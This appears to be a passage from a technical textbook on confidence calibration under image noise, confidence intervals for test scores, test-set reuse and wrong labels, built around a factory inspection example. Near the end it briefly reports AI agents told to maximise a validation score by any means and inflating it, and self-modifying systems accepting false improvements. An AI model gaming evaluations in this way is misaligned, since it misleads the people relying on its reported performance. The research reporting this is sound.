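A higher temperature would narrow the gap, but the clean photographs provide no evidence that one is needed. If 6% of the answers with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 are wrong on clean inputs, $T = 1$ is about right. If noise raises that share to 26%, the right value is about 2.

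### Calibration on corrupted inputs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how well different methods keep a network calibrated when the inputs change. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested them on copies of each test set with 16 types of corruption at 5 severities each. For temperature scaling, they set the temperature on clean validation images.

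They also tried two methods that average several predictions. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout averages many runs of one network, with a random part switched off in each run. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, for the median corrupted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

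| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On images, the temperature fitted to clean data worked better than no temperature scaling, but it left a large calibration error on the harder sets. The ensemble did best on those sets. Five networks were enough for most of its advantage. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's larger number of weights doesn't explain the gain.

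A temperature fitted on clean data can also make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

Minderer and colleagues tested image models from 16 families, many of them on a corrupted version of ImageNet. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, lost calibration more slowly as corruption increased than older convolutional networks such as ResNets. This was true with or without a temperature fitted on clean images. Larger models tended to be better calibrated under strong corruption but slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

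But a vision transformer can still be badly overconfident. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, calibrated one on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested it under 15 types of corruption. These are some of their ECE values, again in percentage points:

| Test images | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Quantile-adaptive scaling |
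|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.79 | 9.43 | 2.26 |
| All corruptions, severity 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 3.35 |
| All corruptions, severity 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 5.42 |
| All corruptions, severity 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 9.89 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 55.53 | 48.71 | 18.74 |
| Shot noise, severity 5 | 54.74 | 48.53 | 19.67 |
| Impulse noise, severity 5 | 57.22 | 50.28 | 20.29 |

At the highest severity, the three kinds of noise were far worse than the average corruption. With ordinary temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 50 points.

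The new method gives each input its own temperature,

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b,$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of clean validation images whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. Developers fit $a$ and $b$ by minimising the log loss on those images, and answers with low confidence get a higher temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the improvement to ranks being more stable than raw confidences when the inputs change. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the ranks are relative to the clean images. If noise lowers the confidence of an answer, it also lowers its rank and so raises its temperature. The method may work mainly by amplifying whatever drop in confidence the noise causes.

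The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The method's own developers ran the comparison, and they used only one network on the corrupted images. Their ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 9.43 points on clean images, which is surprisingly high given that it was fitted on clean images, so this baseline may have been weak. Under severe noise, the new method was no better than feature clipping, an existing method that limits the network's internal values and changes some of its answers. Feature clipping had an ECE of 18.68 points under Gaussian noise, and none of the methods fitted on clean images came close to good calibration at that severity.

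### Stated and internal confidence

Developers can measure a text-generating model's confidence by asking it to write down a number or by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compares these methods on two models that answer questions about images. Each has about two billion weights, which is small by current standards. The models had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs from four options, first with clean images and then with six kinds of degradation at three severities.

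The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The other, SmolVLM, rarely gave a number at all. To measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Ferdous used the AUC, here the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Three of the conditions for Qwen2-VL were:

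| Images | Accuracy | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weak evidence because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs leaves only one wrong answer, while the second row has about eight. Internal confidence was also more informative than stated confidence in most other conditions, though many of those had few errors too. Internal confidence still looks like the better of the two for this model. For SmolVLM, several internal results were indistinguishable from chance.

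The most important result for robustness came from the very dark images, which also had Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell by 77 points, while stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and internal confidence by 5.7. Guessing among the four options would have been 25% accurate. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal AUC was only 0.54. The other five degradations reduced accuracy much less.

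Ferdous also fitted a temperature on clean images, where the model was slightly underconfident, and got $T = 0.50$, which raises confidence. This cut the ECE on clean images from 9.0 to 0.2 points but increased it on very dark images from 65.0 to 75.6. The increase follows from the formula. If we treat right and wrong as the two classes, $T = 0.5$ raises a confidence of 0.87 to 0.98, while accuracy on the very dark images stays at 22%.

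### Remedies, and what they require

Developers can do better if they know something about the noise in advance. How much they need to know depends on the method:

| Method | Needed for fitting | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| One $T$ for all conditions | Labelled examples with the expected mixture of noise | Nothing further |
| One $T$ per noise condition | Labelled examples from each condition | The condition of each input, or a batch of unlabelled inputs from one condition |
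| $T$ predicted from the input | Labelled examples from several known conditions | The network's internal features |
| Quantile-adaptive scaling | Clean labelled examples | Nothing further |
| Ensemble | No information about the noise | Five to ten times the computation |

The simplest remedy is to fit $T$ on noisy validation data. The factory can reuse the noisy copies of its validation photographs that it already has from tuning, with the right labels. But a single $T$ is a compromise. If clean photographs need $T = 1.2$ and very grainy ones need $T = 2.5$, a value in between makes the network underconfident on the clean ones and overconfident on the grainy ones.

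In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature on ImageNet images pooled from 76 conditions, one clean and 75 corrupted. The network was well calibrated on the pooled images but not on individual conditions such as severe Gaussian noise. A factory that checks only the pooled ECE would miss this miscalibration, so it should compute the ECE for each condition separately.

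Fitting one $T$ per condition removes the compromise, but the factory must then know which condition a new photograph belongs to. It could measure the light over the line. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) avoid the need for this measurement in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. They corrupt the validation images at several severities and fit a temperature for each. Then they compute the average confidence on a batch of new, unlabelled images and use the temperature from the corrupted set with the closest average confidence.

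The validation images do not need the same type of corruption as the new images. In one of their examples, the new images had an elastic distortion and the validation images were pixelated, and the calibration error was lowest where the average confidences were closest. But the method relies on confidence falling along with accuracy. On Ferdous's very dark images, confidence hardly changed, so the method would probably select a mildly corrupted set and a temperature that is far too low. A batch that mixes clean and noisy images would also make the selection unreliable.

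Yu and colleagues predict the temperature from the input, so they don't have to identify the condition. They first fit a temperature for each known condition, then use linear regression to predict it from the network's internal features, so that each new image gets its own temperature. In their main test with corrupted ImageNet images, they fitted the method on clean images and on corruptions at severities 1 and 5, and tested it on severities 2 to 4 as well. For a ResNet-50, the average ECE per condition at these new severities was 6.87 points without calibration, 5.70 with one pooled temperature and 4.55 with predicted temperatures.

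These new severities lie between the ones used for fitting, which makes the test fairly easy. A harder test used microscope images of cells from 14 new laboratory experiments after fitting on four others. The ECE fell from 26.22 points without calibration to 13.78 with a single temperature and 5.25 with predicted temperatures. Yu and colleagues' theoretical analysis supports this kind of transfer only if the new condition resembles a mixture of the known ones, so it offers no guarantee for a type of noise unlike anything in the validation data.

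Good calibration under noise also makes it possible to estimate accuracy without labels, by averaging the network's confidence over the inputs. On the corrupted ImageNet images at new severities, this estimate was off by 1.70 points on average with predicted temperatures and by 3.96 points with one pooled temperature. The factory could use the estimate to notice a drop in accuracy before an inspector has labelled any photographs, as long as the noise resembles what the developers prepared for.

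### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs the factory 20 times as much as an inspection. An inspection then pays off whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, so the factory should refer every answer with a confidence below 95% to an inspector. This rule depends on calibration. If answers with 96% confidence are right only 85% of the time on grainy photographs, the factory accepts them without inspection, at an expected cost of three inspections each.

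The factory could instead send the inspector a fixed share of photographs, such as the 5% with the lowest confidence. With two classes, a single temperature $T$ does not change the order of the confidences, so a poor choice of $T$ would not affect which photographs the inspector sees. However, the inspector would get no more photographs on a dim day, when the network makes more mistakes.

For either rule, a more accurate network may be more useful than a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks in a setting where refusing to answer carries a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower penalty overall at every ratio of penalties they tried, for refusal rates of up to 70%.

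Neither rule works if wrong answers no longer tend to have lower confidence than right ones. At an AUC of 0.5, sending 20% of the photographs to an inspector catches only about 20% of the errors, and a single temperature cannot fix this in a two-class network. Ferdous therefore recommends checking an image's quality before the model processes it. The factory could measure the brightness and grain of every photograph and send a part straight to the inspector if either is outside the range on which the developers checked the network's calibration.

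## What a test score guarantees

The factory's finished network misclassified 200 of the 5,000 test photographs, so its measured error $\hat{E}$ is 4%. We write $E$ for the share of wrong answers over all the photographs the line will ever produce. Under two conditions, statistical theory gives a limit on how far $\hat{E}$ is likely to be from $E$.

The first condition is that the developers fixed the network before the test, without using the test photographs to train, tune or choose it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, describe this independence as arguably the core assumption of machine learning. The second condition is that the test examples are independent draws from the population of interest. The guarantee requires nothing else of the network, which can have a billion weights and have memorized its entire training set.

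### Intervals for a single score

If the $n$ test examples are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution when there are many errors. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval,

$$\hat{E} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{E}(1-\hat{E})}{n}}.$$

The factory's 95% confidence interval is 4% plus or minus 0.54 percentage points. If the factory repeated the test many times with new photographs, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain $E$.

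The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, doesn't use the normal approximation. It contains every error rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or fewer. For the factory it runs from about 3.5% to 4.6%, almost the same as the normal interval. The two differ more when there are few errors. Suppose the test set contains 30 parts with a rare type of crack, and the network classifies one photograph of each correctly. The normal interval then contains only 0%, which is absurd, while the exact interval extends up to 11.6%.

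Hoeffding's bound is cruder but holds for any sample size and any error rate:

$$P\bigl(|\hat{E}-E| > \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the accepted risk of being wrong, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the bound is 1.92 points. It is so much wider mainly because it does not account for an error rate near 4% fluctuating less than one near 50%. A guarantee of plus or minus one point would require 18,445 photographs.

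### Ten photographs of each part

These figures all depend on the photographs being independent, but the factory photographed each part ten times. Suppose the correlation between errors on two photographs of the same part is $\rho = 0.3$. Then, at an overall error of 4%, if the network gets one photograph of a part wrong, it gets any other photograph of that part wrong about 33% of the time.

With $m$ photographs per part, the correlation multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect,

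$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7.$$

The 5,000 photographs are therefore only as informative as $5{,}000/3.7 \approx 1{,}351$ independent ones. Hoeffding's bound also applies to averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so the factory can use the share of wrong answers on each part as one such number and set $n = 500$. This requires no assumption about the correlation.

| Method | Assumption | Margin around 4% (points) |
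|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 5,000 independent photographs | 0.54 |
| Normal interval | 500 independent parts, correlation 0.3 within a part | 1.04 |
| Hoeffding | 5,000 independent photographs | 1.92 |
| Hoeffding | 500 independent parts, any correlation | 6.1 |

The factory should use the second row. If a customer requires an error below 5%, the network appears to pass based on the first row, but the upper end of the interval in the second row is 5.04%.

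The factory can calculate the share of wrong answers for each part, take the standard deviation of those 500 shares and divide it by $\sqrt{500}$. This gives the correct standard error without a separate estimate of $\rho$.

Taking more photographs of the same parts would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number per part, the margin would be 0.94 points at this correlation. One photograph each of 5,000 different parts would reduce it to 0.54. Noise that many photographs share causes the same problem. If the test photographs come from only ten mornings, and the lamps vary from morning to morning, the factory has closer to ten observations of how lighting affects the network.

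### Several networks on one test set

Suppose the factory scores 50 networks on the test set and wants a margin that holds for all of them at once. The chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the 50 separate chances. This step is called the union bound. For $k$ networks it gives the inequality that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take as their starting point:

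$$P\bigl(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 independent photographs, the margin is 1.92 points for one network, 2.76 for 50, 3.26 for a thousand and 4.18 for a million. A test set can therefore support a great many comparisons if the developers fix all the networks in advance.

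Hoeffding's bound understates how many networks a test set can score accurately. With 50,000 images, it guarantees that every score is within one percentage point of the network's true accuracy for up to 550 networks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does the same calculation with exact binomial probabilities, for networks with an accuracy of 75.6%, and gets 257,397 networks.

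Separate intervals are the wrong way to decide which of two networks is better. Suppose network A makes 200 errors on the 5,000 photographs and network B makes 170, with 150 errors in common. The difference is 0.6 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of plus or minus 0.74, so B's lead could be due to chance. But the difference comes entirely from the photographs that only one network got wrong, 50 for A and 20 for B. A paired calculation takes this into account and narrows the margin to plus or minus 0.33, so B is probably better. Correlation within parts would widen this margin too. Blum and Hardt recommend paired tests for competitions because rival entries tend to fail on the same examples.

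### Why clean test data cannot settle robustness to noise

So far, more data has always narrowed the margin. But even unlimited clean test data may not help at all with robustness to noise, as a very small example shows.

Let the right answer $y$ be either $1$ or $-1$, and let each input consist of two numbers, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.1y$. One classifier answers with the sign of $x_1$ and another with the sign of $x_2$. Neither ever makes an error on a clean input. Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both numbers. A classifier that reads a feature of size $c$ makes an error when the noise is large enough to flip the sign, which has the probability

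$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Classifier | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_1$ | 0% | $\Phi(-2) = 2.3\%$ |
| Sign of $x_1 + x_2$ | 0% | $\Phi(-1.56) = 6.0\%$ |
| Sign of $x_2$ | 0% | $\Phi(-0.2) = 42.1\%$ |

All three classifiers give identical answers on every clean input that can occur, so no clean test set can distinguish them, no matter how large it is or how carefully the developers kept it secret. A hundred noisy examples would be plenty, since the first classifier would make about two errors on them and the last about 42.

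The guarantee still holds here, because each classifier's error on clean inputs is close to its test score. It doesn't cover the noisy inputs, which come from a different population. In the factory, one network might recognize a defective part by a broad dark crack and another by a faint change in sheen that always accompanies the crack. Both could have 4% error on clean photographs, but only the first might still work in dim light. Because the example is deliberately extreme, it shows only that clean scores can be uninformative about noise, not how often they are.

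### How repeated use breaks the guarantee

The other condition fails when developers score a network, change it in response to the score, and test the new version on the same photographs. Hoeffding's bound applies to the first network but not to the second, because the second depends on those photographs through the first score.

The union bound still works if it covers every network the developers might have built in response to any possible scores. A test set of $n$ examples can produce $n+1$ different scores, so, as Mania and colleagues point out, developers who follow a fixed rule could end up with any of $(n+1)^{k-1}$ networks after $k$ rounds. For 50 rounds on 5,000 photographs, this widens the margin from 2.76 points to about 20.5.

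This is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows the danger is real. The attacker doesn't even look at the inputs:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers for a test set of 5,000 examples with two classes.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%. There will be about 500, with an average accuracy of about 50.6%.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

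Each list's small advantage is pure luck, but the majority vote combines the advantages of all 500 lists. When 500 lists are each right 50.6% of the time, their majority vote is right about 60% of the time. On new examples, its accuracy is still 50%. This ten-point error is about three times the 3.26-point margin that would cover a thousand networks fixed in advance.

Ordinary-looking work can also inflate a held-out score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a randomly chosen label. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data.

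Both papers propose limiting what the developers learn from each test. Dwork and colleagues' method compares the training score with the held-out score and reveals the held-out score, with some noise added, only if the two clearly disagree. In their experiment this prevented the overfitting. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

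In an even stricter version, developers learn only whether a submission is better than the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate the margin for this version with 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. It is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, compared with 20.5 when developers see every exact score. The factory could do this by giving the test photographs to a colleague who reports only whether each submission is better than the best so far.

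### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

By 2018, researchers had been comparing networks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, often tuning on them directly. In theory, this reuse could have badly inflated the published accuracies. Recht and colleagues tested whether it had by building a new CIFAR-10 test set, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* extended the work to ImageNet in 2019.

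For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger image collection it came from and matched its mix of search keywords within each class. One researcher selected images by the original instructions, a second checked them, and they removed near-duplicates of the old images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images of a similar age to the originals from the photo site Flickr, and had at least ten paid online workers judge each image for whether it showed its class.

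Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
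| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The increase in error has three possible components:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{new}} - \hat{E}_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{old}} - \hat{E}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting to the old test set}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})}_{\text{harder images}} + \underbrace{(\hat{E}_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

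Chance can explain very little of the drop in accuracy on the new test images, since the 95% interval for 10,000 images is at most one point either way. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared many networks to test whether the drop came from overfitting to the old test images or from a difference between the old and new images. Later networks had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have shrunk their advantage on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images.

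These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a network at 98% has less room to fall than one at 86%. The 2019 study accounts for this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each network a skill. Making all images harder by the same amount then lowers $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ by the same amount for every network. On that scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table fall by 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, so the gaps between them barely change. The ImageNet models fall by 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31, slightly more for the better ones. Six models are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits well with harder images and suggests that later networks overfit only slightly more, if at all.

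### Why the new images were harder

The most direct evidence for harder images comes from the choice of ImageNet photographs. The researchers recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
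| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, yet accuracy varied by 14 points. The matched set should have been as easy as the old images, whose average selection frequency was 0.71, and it remained unclear why it was harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. Ten workers give only a noisy measurement of how recognizable an image is. Most images in the Flickr pool were less recognizable than those in ImageNet, so when a Flickr image had a high measured frequency, it was often due to chance. The matching therefore picked images that were harder than their measured frequencies suggested, much as picking the best of 50 validation scores favours networks that scored well partly by chance.

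When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. That remainder could come from other differences between the images or from overfitting, and their method cannot separate the two. The original comparison also cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

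For judging a test score, the drop in accuracy matters more than exactly how it is divided among causes. Researchers carefully tried to repeat the original data collection and added no noise, but the error of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 still rose from 6.5% on the original test set to 14.8% on the new one. The original score's confidence interval, about half a point either way, did not account for a rise this large.

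### Evidence on reuse from 2026

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on test data directly. In each run they split the data afresh and trained a network with each of 30 random combinations of settings. They then chose one network by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for eight architectures on each of five datasets, which took 36,000 trained models. Three of the datasets were:

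| Dataset | Average gain from choosing on the test set, by architecture | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 points | 48.3% |
| MNIST-1D (a small variant of MNIST) | 0.72–1.56 points | 41.2% |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 points | 12.9% |

In nearly all the runs with no gain, both methods had picked the same network. The architectures' ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the networks chosen on test data had no detectable advantage.

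Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they report it. That is reasonable for ranking networks that were all tuned the same way. It is less reassuring for a factory that needs an unbiased error rate, or for a comparison where only some of the networks were tuned on the test set. The experiment also covers only one random search of 30 tries, and developers who adjust their networks after seeing each score could overfit more.

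The effect is small partly because networks tend to make errors on the same images. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If both models have an error rate of about 24%, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their errors, which would reduce the amount luck adds to the best model's score by more than a third.

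Bertran and colleagues propose a related explanation, that successful networks have short descriptions. They let AI agents, programs that write and run their own training code, search for good models using a validation set. A second agent then received only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). It largely matched the first agent's results, so those results can't have required much information about the validation examples. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when a second agent worked from the summary.

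Automated search can also overfit without such instructions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that score better on a fixed evaluation set. Even with 10,000 evaluation examples, one system accepted 71 false improvements.

The result most relevant to noise tests concerns benchmarks that report several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when a submission can be best by many different criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test set must, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

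Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, using feedback only about submissions that set a new record. The attacker's final model ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in an average of 95% of trials when the benchmark revealed results by task, and 49% when it revealed only an overall score. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

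A noise test that reports a separate error for each type and severity of corruption gives developers this richer feedback. If the factory uses the breakdown to improve its network, it should take the final scores from parts that were not used to produce it.

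## Wrong labels in the held-out data

The guarantees for a test score apply to how often the network disagrees with the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong. If an inspector labeled a cracked part as sound, the test counts a network as wrong for detecting the crack and right for missing it. How much this distorts the score depends mostly on whether the inspectors' mistakes are random or follow a pattern that a network can learn.

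### Memorizing wrong labels in training

Classical learning theory attributes a model's success on new examples to limits on what the model can fit. Zhang and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). As in the textbook demonstration with shuffled MNIST labels, several standard networks easily fitted random training labels but did no better than chance on the test data. The same networks, trained the same way on true labels, do well on new examples, so the networks and training method alone cannot explain that success. Techniques against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, sometimes improved test results but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good ones.

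Later work showed that networks do more than memorize, even with such data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) first reported that they often learn simple patterns before they fit noise. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation. The networks still learned useful features, and only their last layers fitted the random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels still give substantially different answers on unseen inputs.

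Haphazard wrong labels in the training set tend to cause scattered errors on new inputs, which a correctly labelled test set will reveal. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on a small set of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 30% of the training labels wrong, its accuracy on correct test labels fell from 73.6% to 64.1%. The accuracy of a network that had first learned from the images without labels fell only from 80.7% to 78.7%.

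### The score when labels are wrong by chance

Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability $\eta$, whether or not the network classifies that photograph correctly. With two classes, the network disagrees with the label if exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong they agree, and the score counts the answer as correct. For a network with true error $E$, this gives

$$\text{observed error} = \eta(1-E) + (1-\eta)E = \eta + (1-2\eta)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{\text{observed error} - \eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

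The factory observed an error of 4%. If inspectors mislabelled 10 of the 500 test parts, $\eta$ is 2% and the true error is $0.02/0.96$, or about 2.1%. The 5,000 photographs then divide as follows:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 4,798 | 98 |
| Network wrong | 102 | 2 |

Nearly half of the 200 apparent errors are mistakes by the inspectors. But the correction is sensitive to $\eta$. The true error would be 3.1% if $\eta$ were 1%, and 1.1% if $\eta$ were 3%.

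*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the formula for $c$ classes when every wrong label is equally likely. The factor $1-2\eta$ becomes $1 - c\eta/(c-1)$, because with more than two classes a wrong answer can differ from a wrong label. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% of the labels wrong, and its scores on noisy and clean labels closely matched this linear relationship throughout training.

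Under the formula, observed error is never below $\eta$, even for a perfect network. An observed error well below $\eta$ therefore suggests that the network agrees with wrong labels more often than chance would allow. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found a similar pattern in four well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and VQA v2.0 (questions about images), where the reported error rates of leading models were lower than the share of flawed questions. This is only weak evidence that the models had learned the mistakes, because some of the flawed questions were ambiguous, and a model can give the labeled answer to an ambiguous question without repeating a mistake.

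Wrong labels also make a network look more robust to noise than it is. The network that the factory trained with medium noise had an observed error of 4% on clean photographs and 9% on noisy ones. With $\eta$ at 2%, the true errors are 2.1% and 7.3%, so noise multiplies the error by 3.5 rather than the observed 2.25. Wrong labels don't affect the network's stability, which is measured without labels.

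Wrong labels also distort calibration. Answers that are right 99% of the time agree with the labels only about 97% of the time. A temperature fitted to those labels makes the network underconfident, so the factory refers too many parts to its inspector.

### When the ranking survives

For two networks A and B, haphazard label errors change the difference between the scores to

$$(1-2\eta)(E_A - E_B).$$

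As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better network still has the lower expected score. But the difference between the networks' expected scores is smaller, so the developers need more photographs to detect it. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, they need about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many photographs in a paired comparison, which is 9% more at $\eta = 2\%$ and nearly three times as many at 20%.

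This depends on label errors being equally likely in both classes. Real inspectors probably overlook defects more often than they invent them. Suppose they passed one in five defective parts as sound and made no other mistakes. One part in ten is defective, so $\eta$ is again 2%. Two networks might then compare as follows, if the networks' errors are unrelated to which defective parts the inspectors passed:

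| Network | Defective photographs passed (of 500) | Sound photographs rejected (of 4,500) | True error | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 45 | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| B | 25 | 99 | 2.5% | 4.3% |

Network B is better, but network A has the lower observed error because some of the defective parts it passes are mislabeled as good. Toner and Storkey prove that the network with the lowest error on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best one for any data and any set of candidates only if all wrong labels are equally likely for every example and the right label remains the most common.

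A weaker guarantee covers the factory's case. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that every class keeps its right label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. A perfect network then has the lowest possible observed error, $\eta$, and any other network's true error is at most

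$$\frac{\text{observed error} - \eta}{g},$$

where $g$ is the smallest gap between the probability of a right label and that of a wrong one. Here defective parts have the right label 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, so $g = 0.6$. The true errors of A and B can be at most 3.5% and 3.8%. These limits are useful for deciding whether a network is good enough, but they cannot show which of the two is better.

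### When a network learns the labellers' mistakes

The ranking can fail much more badly if the inspectors' mistakes have a visible pattern. Suppose all ten mislabelled test parts have the same kind of hairline crack, which inspectors also overlooked in the training set. One network learns to classify such parts as sound, while another correctly classifies them as defective.

| Network | Errors on the 4,900 correctly labelled photographs | Apparent errors on the 100 mislabelled ones | Observed error | True error |
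|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the inspectors | 100 | 0 | 2% | 4% |
| Recognizes the cracks | 150 | 100 | 5% | 3% |

The worse network's observed score is three points better. The correction formula makes the comparison more misleading, because it estimates the copying network's true error as 0%.

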